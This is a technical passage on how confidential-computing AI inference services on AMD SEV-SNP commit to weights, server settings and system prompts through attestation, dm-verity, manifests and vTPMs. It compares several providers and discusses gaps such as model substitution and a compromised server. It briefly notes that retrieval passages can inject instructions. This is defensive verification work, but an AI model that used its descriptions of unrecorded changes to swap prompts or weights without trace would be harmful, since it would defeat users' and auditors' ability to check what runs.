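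HOST_DATA would then commit to the weights through a chain of checks. It contains the hash of the init-data, which contains the policy. The policy fixes the server's image and command, and the command contains the root hash that the kernel uses to check each block.

The startup program should be in the same container as the server. A dm-verity tool built like Red Hat's tool for encrypted volumes would run in a separate container that starts before the main one. Under a Contrast policy, the host could skip that container and give the server an unchecked volume.

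The company can put the prompt's hash in the start command as well, for the startup program to check against the mounted file.

### Keeping secrets out of init-data

Init-data is not encrypted. The *Initdata Specification* states that the untrusted host can see the plaintext, and anyone can reverse the gzip compression and base64 encoding without a key. Edgeless Systems adds that any Kubernetes user with permission to view pods can retrieve the policy. If an environment variable takes its value from a Kubernetes Secret, which is meant for sensitive data such as passwords, that value may also appear in the policy. A company that passed a confidential system prompt this way could therefore expose it.

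Red Hat's guide is misleading because it presents init-data as a way to give a pod "sensitive or workload-specific data" and lists a cryptographic key for authentication among the possible contents. A public key would do no harm, but the host could read a private key or a password placed in init-data.

The company should instead put Trustee's address in the init-data and have the guest fetch secrets after attestation. Confidential Containers supports this with sealed secrets. The pod's description contains a reference to the secret, and the guest exchanges the reference for the real value once Trustee has accepted its evidence.

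In the version that Red Hat described in June 2026, these references had a placeholder instead of a signature. A hostile control plane could therefore point a reference to another secret that Trustee would release to the same guest, such as an older prompt or one written for a different customer. The company can include a salted hash of the right prompt in the init-data and store the salt with the prompt in Trustee, so that the server can reject any other prompt.

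## How do AI services in operation commit to the model they run?

Tinfoil and Cohere both sell access to AI models that run in confidential VMs on AMD hardware. Tinfoil's launch digest depends on a hash of the model weights. Cohere publishes reference values for the firmware, kernel, container policy and GPU, but not for the weights. Other services publish less about how they commit to a model, and few document using HOST_DATA.

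### Tinfoil's configuration file

Tinfoil's manifest is a file named tinfoil-config.yml. For the example company, the main entries might look like this:

```yaml
cvm-version: "<image version>"
cpus: 32
memory: 262144
gpus: 8

models:
  - name: "example-70b"
    repo: "example/chat-70b@<commit>"
    mpk: "9f2c…41_<size>_<identifier>"

containers:
  - name: "server"
    image: "example/model-server@sha256:b7d0…e8"
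    command: ["--model", "/tinfoil/mpk/mpk-9f2c…41",
              "--max-model-len", "131072"]
```

The repo entry names one exact version of a model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The mpk entry begins with the dm-verity root hash. In Tinfoil's sample, for a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, the number after the hash is 62578683904. This is probably the size of the disk image in bytes, since 31 billion parameters at two bytes each take up about 62 GB.

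The container entry fixes the server's image and its command, including settings such as the context length. The path to the weights also contains the root hash, so the command points the server at the volume with that hash.

Tinfoil puts the file's SHA-256 hash on the kernel command line, which makes the launch digest depend on every entry in the file. According to Tinfoil, the guest then starts as follows:

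1. The firmware loads the kernel and the initial ramdisk.
2. The startup software hashes the configuration file on disk and compares the result with the hash on the command line.
3. It mounts the weights as a read-only volume through dm-verity, using the root hash from the file.
4. It starts the server's container with the settings in the file, along with a program that handles the encrypted connections from users.

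The sample file has no entry for a system prompt. Tinfoil's inference service uses the chat-completions interface, and callers normally send a system prompt with each request, so the operator may have no prompt to commit to. A company that runs its own chat product on Tinfoil's hosting could put its prompt, or the prompt's hash, in the container's image or command. If the company instead delivered the prompt as a secret after boot, the configuration's hash wouldn't cover the prompt's text.

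An operator who could log in to a running guest could bypass all of this. Tinfoil doesn't allow such logins by default. For troubleshooting, a customer can start a separate debug instance with remote login, but Tinfoil says that debug instances fail attestation and that its client software won't connect to them.

### A public record of expected digests

Users still need to know which launch digest to expect. Tinfoil requires the configuration file to be in a public GitHub repository. When someone tags a release, a GitHub workflow calculates the expected measurements and signs them. The signature goes into Sigstore's public log, where entries can be added but not removed. The server's container image can stay private, but then outsiders can't inspect the program that its hash identifies.

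Tinfoil's client software runs on the user's device. Before sending any data, it checks the attestation report against AMD's root certificate, compares the measurement with the logged value, and confirms that its encrypted connection uses the key in the report. The client may fetch the evidence through Tinfoil's caching servers, which could withhold it but couldn't forge it, because the client checks AMD's and Sigstore's signatures itself.

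The log makes a secret substitution difficult, but Tinfoil could still change the model openly. If it published a release with a 4-bit version of the weights, that release would get a valid log entry, and a client that accepts any release from the repository would connect to it. Users can guard against this by reading each new configuration or by pinning, which means telling the client to accept only a particular release. Tinfoil offers pinning as a beta feature, with these forms:

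| Reference given to the client | What the client accepts |
|---|---|
| owner/repo | Any release from the repository with current evidence of freshness |
| owner/repo@v1.2.3 | Only the release with that tag |
| owner/repo@sha256:… | Only the release whose deployment file has that hash |
| owner/repo@v1.2.3@sha256:… | Only a release that matches both |

A reference without a tag doesn't require the latest release. By default, the evidence of freshness can be at most seven days old, which should limit how long a withdrawn release keeps passing.

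Tinfoil also leaves a public trace of every boot. Each guest generates new connection keys when it starts, requests an attestation report that covers them, and puts a hash of that report in its web certificate. Public logs record all these certificates. An auditor could in principle use the logs to check past launches, but would also need the reports, since the certificates contain only their hashes. Tinfoil has no supported tool for reconstructing this history.

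### The router in front of the models

Users of Tinfoil's inference service connect to a router, which forwards each request to a server running the requested model. The router reads the requests because it also handles functions such as web search. It runs in its own confidential VM, and the client verifies its attestation report. The router then has to verify the model servers on the user's behalf.

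Tinfoil compiles a list into the router's program that assigns each model to one repository. For every server that offers to run a model, the router takes these steps, according to Tinfoil:

1. It fetches the server's attestation report and checks the hardware vendor's signature.
2. It finds the latest release in the model's repository and verifies the logged measurement.
3. It compares this measurement with the one in the report, and sends no requests to a server that doesn't match.
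4. It accepts only the connection key from the report when it forwards requests.

The router repeats the check periodically and whenever a server's key changes. Tinfoil's unattested systems supply the servers' addresses, but they can't change which repository a model belongs to. Changing that would require a new router program, which would have a new measurement.

However, Tinfoil could publish a release with different weights in the *same* repository without changing the router's launch digest, because the router looks up the latest release each time and would admit the new servers. A user who has pinned only the router's release would miss the change. The router also publishes a list of the model releases and measurements it currently accepts, and each response includes the name of the server that produced it. A user can read the list over the verified connection and compare it with the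 public configuration.

*Is private inference real yet?*, Andrew Miller's public registry of attested AI services, describes a model substitution at NEAR AI, a service that uses Intel TDX. On 5 May 2026, a client compared the model's name with the name in the request and found that Qwen3.5-122B had replaced DeepSeek-V3.1. It is unclear whether this was intentional. NEAR AI's gateway had no list of permitted configurations, so it accepted any TDX guest with up-to-date firmware. Tinfoil's router, by contrast, would reject a server from the wrong repository.

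The registry gives Tinfoil "Stage 1", the highest rating it has awarded, because a manual audit found that no operator-controlled input in the attested configuration affects users' prompts. The registry's automated checks show no passes for Tinfoil's models, although some apply only to TDX.

Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, found larger gaps at Venice, another service on TDX. Bednar, who wrote a verification client for Venice, traced a request through an attested gateway to an attested router and then to a GPU server. The gateway recorded the result of its check on the next machine but didn't stop if the check failed. It also built its own program at boot from a stored cache, so the attestation didn't identify the exact code. The measured claims didn't cover the model-serving software or the weights. A Venice user could therefore have good evidence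 that an attested machine had decrypted the prompt, but no evidence of which model answered it.

### What Modelwrap costs

Modelwrap, Tinfoil's packing tool, downloads a fixed version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against the site's checksums and builds the dm-verity volume. Tinfoil timed this for three models. The last two columns of this table are calculated from its results:

| Model | Size | Build time | Data per second | Hash tree at 0.8% |
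|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 s | 0.11 GB | 4 MB |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 min 5 s | 0.75 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 min 25 s | 0.69 GB | 4.4 GB |

At the speeds for the two larger models, the example company's 140 GB would take a little over three minutes. The company has to do this only once for each set of weights and can then copy the finished volume to as many servers as it likes.

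Loading also takes longer with dm-verity. Reading all the files from a fast solid-state disk, with nothing already in memory, took about 80% longer. At an assumed 5 GB a second, a server without dm-verity would load 140 GB in 28 seconds, and one with it would take about 50. Tinfoil expects changes in Linux 6.19 to improve such reads by roughly 35%.

The extra 22 seconds are added only when the model loads, so they hardly matter for a server that runs one model for weeks. A service that loads models on demand would have the delay at every load, and users waiting for the model would notice it.

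Modelwrap also works with weights that a company won't publish. The company builds the volume itself, and users see the same root hash for as long as the weights stay the same. Users can't rebuild the volume to find out which model it contains, so they can use the hash only to check whether the model has changed. If the company also wants to hide the weights from Tinfoil, it can encrypt the volume and send the key to the guest after attestation.

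An auditor can link such a hash to test results. Tinfoil (2026) describes work with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, on testing private models inside confidential VMs. The auditor supplies the test and the AI laboratory supplies the weights, and neither sees what the other supplied. The auditor receives the results and proof of what ran. If the auditor published the weights' root hash with the results, users of a later service with the same root hash would know that the auditor had tested those weights.

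### Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted

Cohere, a company that develops language models, offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. The AMD version runs on Azure, where the hardware's launch digest covers only the paravisor, the layer of Microsoft firmware that provides the virtual TPM, according to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*. The virtual TPM's keys, which REPORT_DATA ties to the hardware report, sign the registers that cover everything else:

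| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| PCR 4 | The boot chain, including the unified kernel image |
| PCR 5 | The disk's partition table |
| PCR 8 | The init-data, which contains the Kata agent policy and the guest's configuration |
| PCR 9 | The kernel command line and the initial ramdisk |
| PCR 11 | Every section of the unified kernel image |

The init-data hash is therefore in a software register. It could be in HOST_DATA if the machine gave Cohere direct control of the launch. The command line contains the dm-verity root hash of the guest's main file system, so PCR 9 also covers that file system.

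The customer runs a Cohere program called the OHTTP proxy, which encrypts requests and checks the evidence. Each time the proxy fetches the service's encryption key, it sends a new random number that the evidence must include. It compares all five registers with approved values from Cohere's public Integritee repository, where each release is signed with Sigstore. If any register doesn't match, the proxy does not connect. Cohere's web application also displays the results, but Cohere warns customers not to rely on them because the display isn't tied to their own connection.

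This evidence doesn't clearly cover the weights. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* states that the measurements include the "inference workload", which may or may not include the model. Neither that page nor *Verifying Your Deployment* lists a hash of the weights or describes checking them when they load. PCR 9's root hash would cover the weights if they were in the main file system, and the Kata policy would cover them if they were in an approved container image. The policy could also fix a root hash in the server's command, but Cohere doesn't state that it uses any of these arrangements.

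To check whether the evidence commits to the weights, a customer would have to trace how the server gets them. Cohere states that the guest image, policy and workload are open source and that anyone can rebuild them, so a customer could look for a weight hash in the source code and follow it to one of the five registers. If there is no such hash, Cohere could change the weights and the customer's proxy would still accept the evidence.

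This probably reflects what Cohere designed the service to do. Cohere's *Security Model* gives the goal that no party involved, including the supplier of the weights, can read customers' prompts or the model's responses. For that, customers need to know that the server's code won't leak data, but not exactly which weights the server has loaded.

NVIDIA's design for confidential AI also treats the weights mainly as a secret to protect. The model provider encrypts them, and a key server releases the key only to a guest with the right measurements. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* specifies that changing the inference server or its relevant settings changes the measurements, which affects whether the guest gets the key. As with any encrypted volume, releasing the key this way doesn't identify the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious guest image from the model provider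 among the threats the design doesn't protect against. To check the model provider, users would also need a published hash of the weights.

### Who uses HOST_DATA?

Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast, runs an AI service called Privatemode. If Privatemode used Contrast and included a hash of the model's weights in the server's command, its HOST_DATA would commit to the model.

Edgeless Systems hasn't confirmed this in its main public descriptions of Privatemode. Its *Confidential AI with NVIDIA* (2026) announced that Privatemode could run large models such as Kimi K2.5 across several NVIDIA GPUs and prove that neither the infrastructure provider nor Edgeless Systems could read users' data. The announcement didn't mention Contrast or explain where Privatemode binds the weights and prompts. The service's source-code repository, *Privatemode AI*, contains every component that users must trust,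 with a reproducible build, so an expert could look for the answer there.

Model identity may have had a lower priority because of how the company's earlier service, Continuum, worked. Edgeless Systems describes a worker program that could start and stop containers of third-party AI code. The code ran in a sandbox that blocked network traffic, and a separate proxy decrypted the prompts and encrypted the answers. The sandbox was meant to keep prompts private even if the AI code was written to leak them, so users could rely on it without inspecting that code. They would still have needed to identify the code and weights to know which model was answering.

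Prem, another company that sells access to models in confidential VMs, does document a use of HOST_DATA. It says the field holds platform configuration data, but this description is too general to show whether the field includes a hash of the weights. Prem's verifier, which can run in the user's browser, also compares the measured values with signed references for the release and the workload. A user would have to find out what those references cover before concluding anything about the model.

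SecretVM, a service from the blockchain project Secret Network, instead includes its manifest in the launch digest. The manifest is a Docker Compose file, which lists containers with their images, commands and settings. According to Secret Network's *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation Report*, MEASUREMENT covers this file along with the firmware, the kernel and its command line, the initial ramdisk and the main file system. It can also cover an archive of the files used to build the containers. MEASUREMENT would therefore cover a system prompt written into the Compose file. To commit to weights on a separate disk, the operator would have to add a root hash and a program to enforce it, as Tinfoil does.

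### How the GPU enters the evidence

SEV-SNP protects the guest's ordinary memory, but not the GPUs that the host attaches. Without a further check, the host could attach a device that records conversations or returns another model's output. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode and can issue their own signed attestation evidence.

Cohere's checks on this evidence establish that the GPU is genuine and of a model that has a confidential mode, that it booted securely with debugging off, and that its firmware matches NVIDIA's reference values. None of these checks identifies the weights in the GPU's memory. Identifying the weights depends on the guest, whose measured code reads the committed weights and sends them to the GPU.

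Tinfoil's guest runs NVIDIA's nvattest tool at startup and stops the boot if a GPU fails, so a user who verifies the AMD report can infer that the GPUs passed. This keeps verification simple for the user, but the GPU result dates from the last boot. If NVIDIA later found a flaw in the GPU's firmware, a guest that had already started would keep running, and its AMD report would look the same as before.

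With Cohere's AMD service, the user's proxy checks both the CPU and the GPU. It sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service and verifies NVIDIA's signature on the reply. The result is recent, but the user has to rely on an online service run by NVIDIA. The CPU and GPU evidence must also be linked, or an operator could combine a CPU report from one machine with GPU evidence from another. SecretVM links them by putting the random number from the GPU's attestation in REPORT_DATA, next to a fingerprint of the connection's certificate. Prem's verifier checks that the CPU and GPU evidence belong to the same session.

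Contrast can do this checking inside the deployment. According to Edgeless Systems' *Caching attestation collateral*, the Coordinator and the Initializer fetch both AMD's certificates and NVIDIA's reference files when they verify another guest.

Checking GPU evidence helps only if the software also checks the signatures. *Is private inference real yet?* uses a verifier from Phala, a company that hosts attested AI services, but this verifier reads NVIDIA's signed verdicts without checking their signatures. The registry acknowledges this fault. Its GPU results therefore show that a service returned a favourable verdict, but not that NVIDIA issued it.

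Models that need several GPUs raise a further problem, because Hopper GPUs such as the H100 don't encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink, a fast direct connection. Tinfoil's guest won't boot with more than one Hopper GPU unless the measured configuration explicitly allows this unencrypted traffic. The example company's 140 GB of weights wouldn't fit on one H100, which has 80 GB of memory. To run the model on H100s without quantising it, the company would have to add that permission to its configuration, where users could see it. Supported Blackwell setups don't need the permission.

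This table compares the services on SEV-SNP. "Not stated" means the company's descriptions of its attestation leave the point unclear, though the service's code might still cover it.

| Service | Where the manifest's hash or contents go | What enforces the commitment | Weights covered? | Server settings covered? | System prompt covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | The configuration's hash is on the kernel command line, under MEASUREMENT | Startup software and dm-verity in the guest; the router and client reject wrong digests | Yes, through the root hash | Yes, through the container's image and command | Only if the operator puts it in the image or configuration |
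| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted on Azure | The init-data hash is in PCR 8 and the command line in PCR 9 | The Kata agent's policy in the guest; the customer's proxy rejects wrong values | Not stated | Yes, as far as the policy and guest configuration fix them | Not stated |
| Privatemode | Not stated | The user's proxy or client software verifies the service | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
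| Prem | HOST_DATA holds platform configuration data | The user's verifier compares measurements with signed references | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| SecretVM | The Compose file is under MEASUREMENT | The verifier compares the launch digest | Only if the operator adds a hash and a check | Yes, if they are in the Compose file | Only if it is in the Compose file or another measured file |

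## What cannot be recorded after launch, and what can make up for it?

Launch-time commitments cover what a guest loads when it starts, but a model server may then run for weeks, during which the company may want to edit the prompt, add an adapter or refresh a database. On Intel TDX, the server could record each change in a runtime register. An SEV-SNP guest can't, because none of the requests it can send to the AMD Secure Processor extends a measurement.

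### The requests a guest can send

AMD's firmware specification, in revision 1.57 from January 2025, defines nine:

| Request | What it does |
|---|---|
| MSG_REPORT_REQ | Returns an attestation report |
| MSG_KEY_REQ | Returns a key derived from a secret in the chip or from a migration agent's key |
| MSG_CPUID_REQ | Checks the processor features that the hypervisor has described to the guest |
| MSG_TSC_INFO_REQ | Returns settings for the guest's clock |
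| MSG_EXPORT_REQ | Saves a guest's context so that the guest can move to another machine |
| MSG_IMPORT_REQ | Loads a saved context on the new machine |
| MSG_ABSORB_REQ | Loads a saved context into a guest that started from a special migration image |
| MSG_ABSORB_NOMA_REQ | Does the same for a guest that has no migration agent |
| MSG_VMRK_REQ | Lets a migration agent supply a root key for a guest during launch |

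The firmware copies the guest's REPORT_DATA into a single report and doesn't save it. The guest context has no field for it or for later measurements. The only measurements the context holds are the launch digest and a separate measurement of the migration image.

The import and absorb requests load a launch digest along with the rest of the saved context. They replace the existing digest without hashing anything into it, so a guest can't use them to build up a history. Replacing the digest also makes a migrated guest's MEASUREMENT only as reliable as the software that carried the context. When a guest without a migration agent absorbs its old context, it takes the digest from that context but keeps the HOST_DATA of its new launch.

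Some fields of the report change while a guest runs, but they describe the platform. The hypervisor can update the AMD Secure Processor's firmware without stopping the guests, and each report contains both the firmware's security version at the guest's launch and the current one.

AMD has published later revisions, and its list of documents includes revision 1.58, from May 2025. The known additions in that revision concern firmware fixes. A Linux kernel patch, *[PATCH v5] crypto/ccp*, adds support for a command that lets the host ask the firmware to apply and confirm a fix for a particular vulnerability. *Releases*, the notes for Google's attestation library, describes two new report fields, one for the fixes in force at launch and one for those currently in force. Neither addition records anything about the guest's own software.

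A public archive of processor manuals, *Index of /x86docs/AMD/SEV/*, has held revision 1.59 since August 2026. Anyone designing a new system should read that revision's chapter on guest messages before relying on the list above. Host software can also query the firmware for the requests it supports. In revision 1.57, the response has one bit for each of the nine requests and the other bits are reserved, so a request to extend a measurement would probably appear as a tenth bit.

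### Six changes the launch fields miss

Suppose the example company launches a guest with version 7 of its manifest, and one of the changes below happens a week later. None of them alters MEASUREMENT or HOST_DATA. Whether measured code could have prevented the change depends on the case:

| Change | How it could happen | What measured code can do |
|---|---|---|
| An adapter is loaded | An administrator sends the running server a request to add it | Leave out this function, or accept only adapters whose hashes are in the manifest |
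| The weights are swapped | The server reloads from another disk, or receives new weights over the network | Read weights only from the committed dm-verity volume, and never reload |
| The system prompt is edited | The server rereads a file, or accepts a new prompt through an administrative interface | Read the prompt once, check its hash and keep using that copy |
| A tool or package is downloaded | The model calls a tool that installs software | Block downloads, or check each package against a hash in the manifest |
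| The retrieval index is updated | New documents enter the database that the server searches | Accept only a fixed index, or only updates signed with an approved key |
| The server is compromised | An attacker exploits a bug in it | Make this harder and limit the damage, but not rule it out |

Adapters, weights and prompts are the easier cases, because a server doesn't need to be able to change them to answer questions. dm-verity checks every block that the server reads from the committed volume, but it isn't enough alone because it doesn't force the server to read from that volume.

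Tools are harder to fix in advance. A model that writes and runs code may need a package that nobody listed, and blocking the download makes the service less useful. The company can confine such packages to a sandbox that has no access to the server's files or memory. A web search tool runs on someone else's computer, so its operator can change the results at any time, even if the manifest fixes the tool's address and the key that identifies it.

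A retrieval index is a searchable store of documents. The server takes passages from it and adds them to the model's input. Those passages can contain instructions, so changing the index can have much the same effect as editing the prompt. A news service that updates its index every hour can't commit to the contents at launch, but it can put a public key in the manifest and have the server reject any update without a valid signature. A verifier then knows who approved the documents, though not what they contain. The updates also need version numbers, for the same reason the manifest does.

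No rule in the manifest can exclude a compromised server. As Asad and colleagues point out, an attacker can exploit a buffer overflow in a confidential guest's kernel just as on any other Linux system. An attacker can also exploit a flaw in the server program, which processes text from untrusted users. An attacker who controls the server can change the prompt in ordinary memory and the weights in GPU memory, and dm-verity won't detect the changes because it checks only disk reads. Parma's inductive argument doesn't cover this case either, since it assumes that the measured code works as intended.

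The company can at least run the server in a container that has no access to the interface for requesting reports, and have a smaller program outside it handle reports and connection keys. An attacker inside the container then can't obtain a report for their own key, but can still send users false answers through the genuine connection.

### Launching a new guest

The cleanest way to change the manifest is to write version 8, stop the guest and launch a new one. The new guest's reports carry the new commitment, and verifiers don't have to trust any additional software. They can also tell the new guest from the old one, because the firmware gives each guest a random 32-byte identifier that appears in its reports for as long as it runs.

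The drawback is that the new guest has to load the weights again, which takes about 50 seconds for the example model's 140 GB at the disk speed assumed earlier. Suppose a full relaunch, including booting and GPU setup, takes three minutes. If the company edits its prompt four times a day, each server loses 12 minutes, or 0.8% of the day. If it edits the prompt every ten minutes, each server loses 30%.

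The company can avoid reloading the weights for every prompt change by splitting the service in two. A small guest holds the system prompt, adds it to each conversation and forwards the result to a large guest that holds the weights. To change the prompt, the company then relaunches only the small guest. Users connect to the small guest and verify it. Its manifest has to include the values it will accept from the large guest, and its code has to check the large guest's values against them.

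Relaunching also clears the guest's memory, so an attacker who has taken over the server loses control of it unless they saved something on a writable disk that the new guest uses. If the company relaunches every night, the attacker has to break in again every day.

The hardware keeps no history of past launches. If the company runs version 8 for an hour on Tuesday and then goes back to version 7, Wednesday's reports won't show it. Users who check the guest each time they connect still learn which manifest applies to their own conversation. An auditor who wants to know what the company ran all week needs a public record of launches, such as the trail of certificates Tinfoil's guests leave.

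### Listing alternatives in advance

A manifest can allow several values for one entry, so that the server can switch between them without a relaunch. The company might write:

```json
"adapters": {"at_most_one_of": ["sha256:61d8…0c", "sha256:f3a7…92"]},
"system_prompt": {"one_of": ["sha256:c35a…91",
                             "sha256:7e10…b4",
                             "sha256:d902…5f"]}
```

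The server may use any of three prompts, with either adapter or none, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 configurations. The report proves that the server started under a manifest that allows only these nine. It doesn't show which of them produced a given answer. The server could, for instance, give an auditor the strictest prompt and everyone else the loosest. A verifier should therefore accept the manifest only if all nine configurations are acceptable.

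This works well for short lists. A company with a separate prompt for each of 1,000 customers could put all 1,000 hashes in one manifest, but each customer would learn very little about which prompt applied to them. A manifest that names a public key instead of a list is even less specific, because it permits every prompt the key's holder ever signs. As with the ID block, this helps users check the company only if someone else, such as an independent auditor, holds the key.

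### Putting the current state in REPORT_DATA

The server can also report which configuration it is using. When a verifier sends a random number, the guest can hash it together with the guest's connection key and the hashes of the current prompt and adapter. The guest puts the result in REPORT_DATA, which has exactly enough room for a 64-byte SHA-512 hash. It sends the individual values along with the attestation report so that the verifier can recompute the hash.

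As with the weight hash in *Attestable Audit*, the verifier can rely on this statement only after inspecting the measured code that produces it. Even then, the statement is good evidence only while the server remains uncompromised, because an attacker who controls the code that fills in the field can keep reporting the approved prompt while the server uses another.

A log makes the statement somewhat stronger. The server can keep a value in its own memory, extend it with each change as it would extend a runtime measurement register, and include the latest value in every report. But a compromised server can set that value to anything.

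Suppose an auditor requests and keeps a report every hour, and an attacker takes over the server at 11:30. The attacker can't produce a different history that leads to the value in the 11:00 report, so every change the server logged before 11:00 stays on the record. The attacker can erase what happened between 11:00 and 11:30, and can leave out everything afterwards. The auditor should also check that the guest's identifier is the same in every report, since otherwise the company could relaunch the guest with an empty log without the auditor noticing.

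Without such an auditor, the log needs to be somewhere the server can't overwrite it.

### A virtual TPM at a higher privilege level

A virtual TPM (vTPM) imitates a physical security chip and could keep the log's hash in one of its platform configuration registers (PCRs). These registers are useful only if neither the host nor the guest's operating system can overwrite them. SEV-SNP makes this possible by dividing a guest into virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs), numbered 0 to 3.

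Level 0 has the most privilege, and software there can decide which memory pages the other levels may read, write or execute. If a guest has no special software for level 0, its whole operating system runs there. Otherwise, a small program runs at level 0 and the operating system runs at level 1, 2 or 3.

AMD calls such a program a secure VM service module, or SVSM. The host loads it at launch with the rest of the initial memory, so the launch digest covers it. The host cannot access a vTPM inside the SVSM because the hardware encrypts the guest's memory, and the guest's operating system cannot access it because the SVSM has blocked access to the vTPM's memory pages.

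A verifier still needs proof that a given vTPM key belongs to the vTPM in the SVSM. An attacker who controls the operating system can run a fake TPM with their own key, request a genuine attestation report and put the hash of the fake key in REPORT_DATA. The verifier can detect this from the report's VMPL field. The firmware only lets a guest request a report for its own privilege level or a less privileged one, so the attacker's report can't show level 0.

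The firmware identifies the requester's level by the key that encrypted the request. Each guest has four such keys, one per level, and the SVSM must keep the key for level 0 away from the operating system. The verifier therefore has to check three fields together:

- MEASUREMENT must match an image that contains the expected SVSM. With an ordinary image, the operating system itself runs at level 0 and could vouch for a fake TPM.
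- The VMPL field must be 0.
- REPORT_DATA must contain the hash of the vTPM's key.

### The e-vTPM prototype

Narayanan, Almási and colleagues (2023), in *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs*, built a vTPM of this kind from open-source parts: QEMU, Linux and Keylime, a program that checks TPM evidence from remote machines. The researchers, from the University of Utah and IBM, describe theirs as the first secure vTPM to use AMD's privilege levels. It works as follows:

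1. The host launches a guest with the SVSM at level 0.
2. The SVSM creates a new vTPM, whose endorsement key (the key that identifies a TPM) has never existed before.
3. The SVSM requests an attestation report with the hash of the public endorsement key in REPORT_DATA.
4. The guest's firmware, boot loader and kernel start at a less privileged level. Each component's hash goes into a PCR, and an entry goes into a log.
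5. After booting, a part of Linux called the integrity measurement architecture (IMA) measures programs and kernel extensions as the system loads them. It adds their hashes to the vTPM as well.
6. A verifier checks the attestation report, then asks the vTPM for a quote, which is a signed copy of its PCRs. The verifier recalculates the PCRs from the logs and compares each entry with a list of acceptable values.

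The "e" stands for ephemeral, because the vTPM keeps nothing when the guest restarts. A physical TPM has a permanent identity from the factory, and earlier vTPMs imitated this by saving their state on disk. That state must be protected from a host that could copy it, swap it for another guest's or restore an old version. An ephemeral vTPM has no saved state to attack. A restart also can't reset its registers unnoticed, because it creates a new endorsement key, which requires a new report.

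This design prevents the guest from using the vTPM to store a disk encryption key from one launch to the next. Narayanan and colleagues say the design's restrictions don't affect attestation. This seems right for an AI server, which can fetch its keys from a key server after each launch, as confidential containers already do.

The prototype also keeps commands to the vTPM and its replies in encrypted guest memory. With a typical vTPM, they pass through the hypervisor, which could change the operating system's request to extend a PCR or forge the reply. In the prototype, the host can still refuse to run the SVSM, so that the vTPM stops responding, but it can't make the vTPM return a false reply.

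The team ran the complete procedure with Keylime, which shows that existing attestation software can work with a vTPM that has no permanent identity. This test doesn't rule out bugs in the SVSM.

### Who could falsify the registers

Many cloud services offer something called a vTPM, and the evidence it gives depends on where it runs:

| Where the vTPM runs | Example | Who could falsify its registers |
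|---|---|---|
| In the host's software | Google's vTPM for guests with the original SEV, as of 2023 | The cloud provider, or an attacker who takes over the hypervisor |
| In a separate confidential VM | CoCoTPM, a research design in which one VM serves many guests | An attacker who breaks into the shared VM |
| In an Intel SGX enclave (a protected area for a single program) | SvTPM, another research design | An attacker who breaks the enclave's protection |
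| In the guest, in the provider's paravisor | Azure's confidential VMs | The provider, which writes the paravisor |
| In the guest, in an SVSM that outsiders can inspect | The e-vTPM | An attacker who finds a bug in the SVSM |

A vTPM that runs in the host's software offers little protection from the host. Narayanan and colleagues count, over ten years, 428 vulnerabilities in the Xen hypervisor, 154 in VMware's and 111 in KVM. They also note that providers had published very little about how their vTPMs worked.

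Even a vTPM of this kind can help users check an AI company, though, if the company rents its machines. The company can't rewrite registers that its cloud provider holds, so a record of its prompt changes there would be good evidence unless the company and the provider colluded. An AI company that runs its own hypervisor could rewrite the registers.

Azure's paravisor, which holds the registers that Cohere's customers check, runs at the highest privilege level in the guest. The hardware isolates it from the host's software, so an attacker who breaks into the hypervisor can't reach the registers. Users still have to trust the provider that wrote the paravisor.

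CoCoTPM doesn't require trust in the hypervisor, but all its guests depend on one shared VM, where a hostile guest could try to block the others or work with an accomplice. A separate vTPM and its guest must also identify each other, or the host could connect the guest to the wrong vTPM. With an SVSM, the same launch digest covers both.

### SVSM in 2026

An operating system and an SVSM from different developers need a common way to communicate, which AMD's *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026) defines. AMD issued the first public draft in August 2022, added the protocols for attestation and vTPMs in January 2023 and released version 1.00 that May. Revision 1.01 followed in March 2026.

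The specification leaves the SVSM's internal design open, and AMD encourages several competing implementations. The operating system can check whether an SVSM is present and which services it offers. It can also send commands to the vTPM and request attestation evidence for all services or a single one. Revision 1.01 introduces a new format for the vTPM's part of this evidence, so a verifier's software may need to handle both the old and new formats.

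The revision also adds two services unrelated to measurement. One emulates the interrupt controller, and the other handles requests from the guest's UEFI firmware. Developers can omit services they don't need, which is worth doing on an AI server because everything at level 0 can read and change the whole guest, including the model server and its users' conversations. A bug in interrupt handling could therefore expose the vTPM's keys.

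If the company uses an SVSM, its users must trust three more pieces of software: the SVSM itself, the TPM program inside it and the cryptographic library that program uses. Users also rely on the firmware, kernel and server to measure things before using them, though the firmware and kernel were already part of the launch image. Intel TDX keeps its runtime registers in a module that every TDX guest already relies on, so recording a change there doesn't require an additional TPM.

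The company also needs control over the launch, because only the host can load an SVSM at level 0. On its own servers, the company can load one by configuring the hypervisor. On a public cloud, this depends on the provider. If the provider doesn't accept custom firmware, as Amazon didn't in early 2025, the company is limited to whatever vTPM the provider supplies.

### What an AI server would record

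IMA measures programs, so on its own it wouldn't record a new system prompt, which is data. The server itself has to hash each prompt, adapter or index and extend a PCR with the hash. It should use a PCR from 0 to 15, because the TPM standard for PCs lets ordinary software reset PCRs 16 and 23.

A day's log for the example company might look like this:

```
08:00  weights_root    9f2c…41
08:00  system_prompt   c35a…91
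14:10  adapter         61d8…0c
16:45  system_prompt   7e10…b4
```

The server must extend the register before it applies each change, so that a malicious adapter can't prevent its own entry.

Suppose an attacker takes over the server at 17:00 through a malformed request. They can't remove the four entries, because the register is in the SVSM's memory and the vTPM offers no command that undoes an extension. They can add misleading entries and change the prompt again without recording the change. The break-in may leave no entry, because the attacker altered a running program and loaded no file. If they then start a new program from disk, IMA measures it in the kernel, which the attacker doesn't yet control, and the next quote shows an unexpected hash.

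The vTPM is therefore better evidence than a log in the server's memory for events before a break-in, but not much better for events after it. It is most useful against a company that changes its prompt through the server's normal interface and later denies it.

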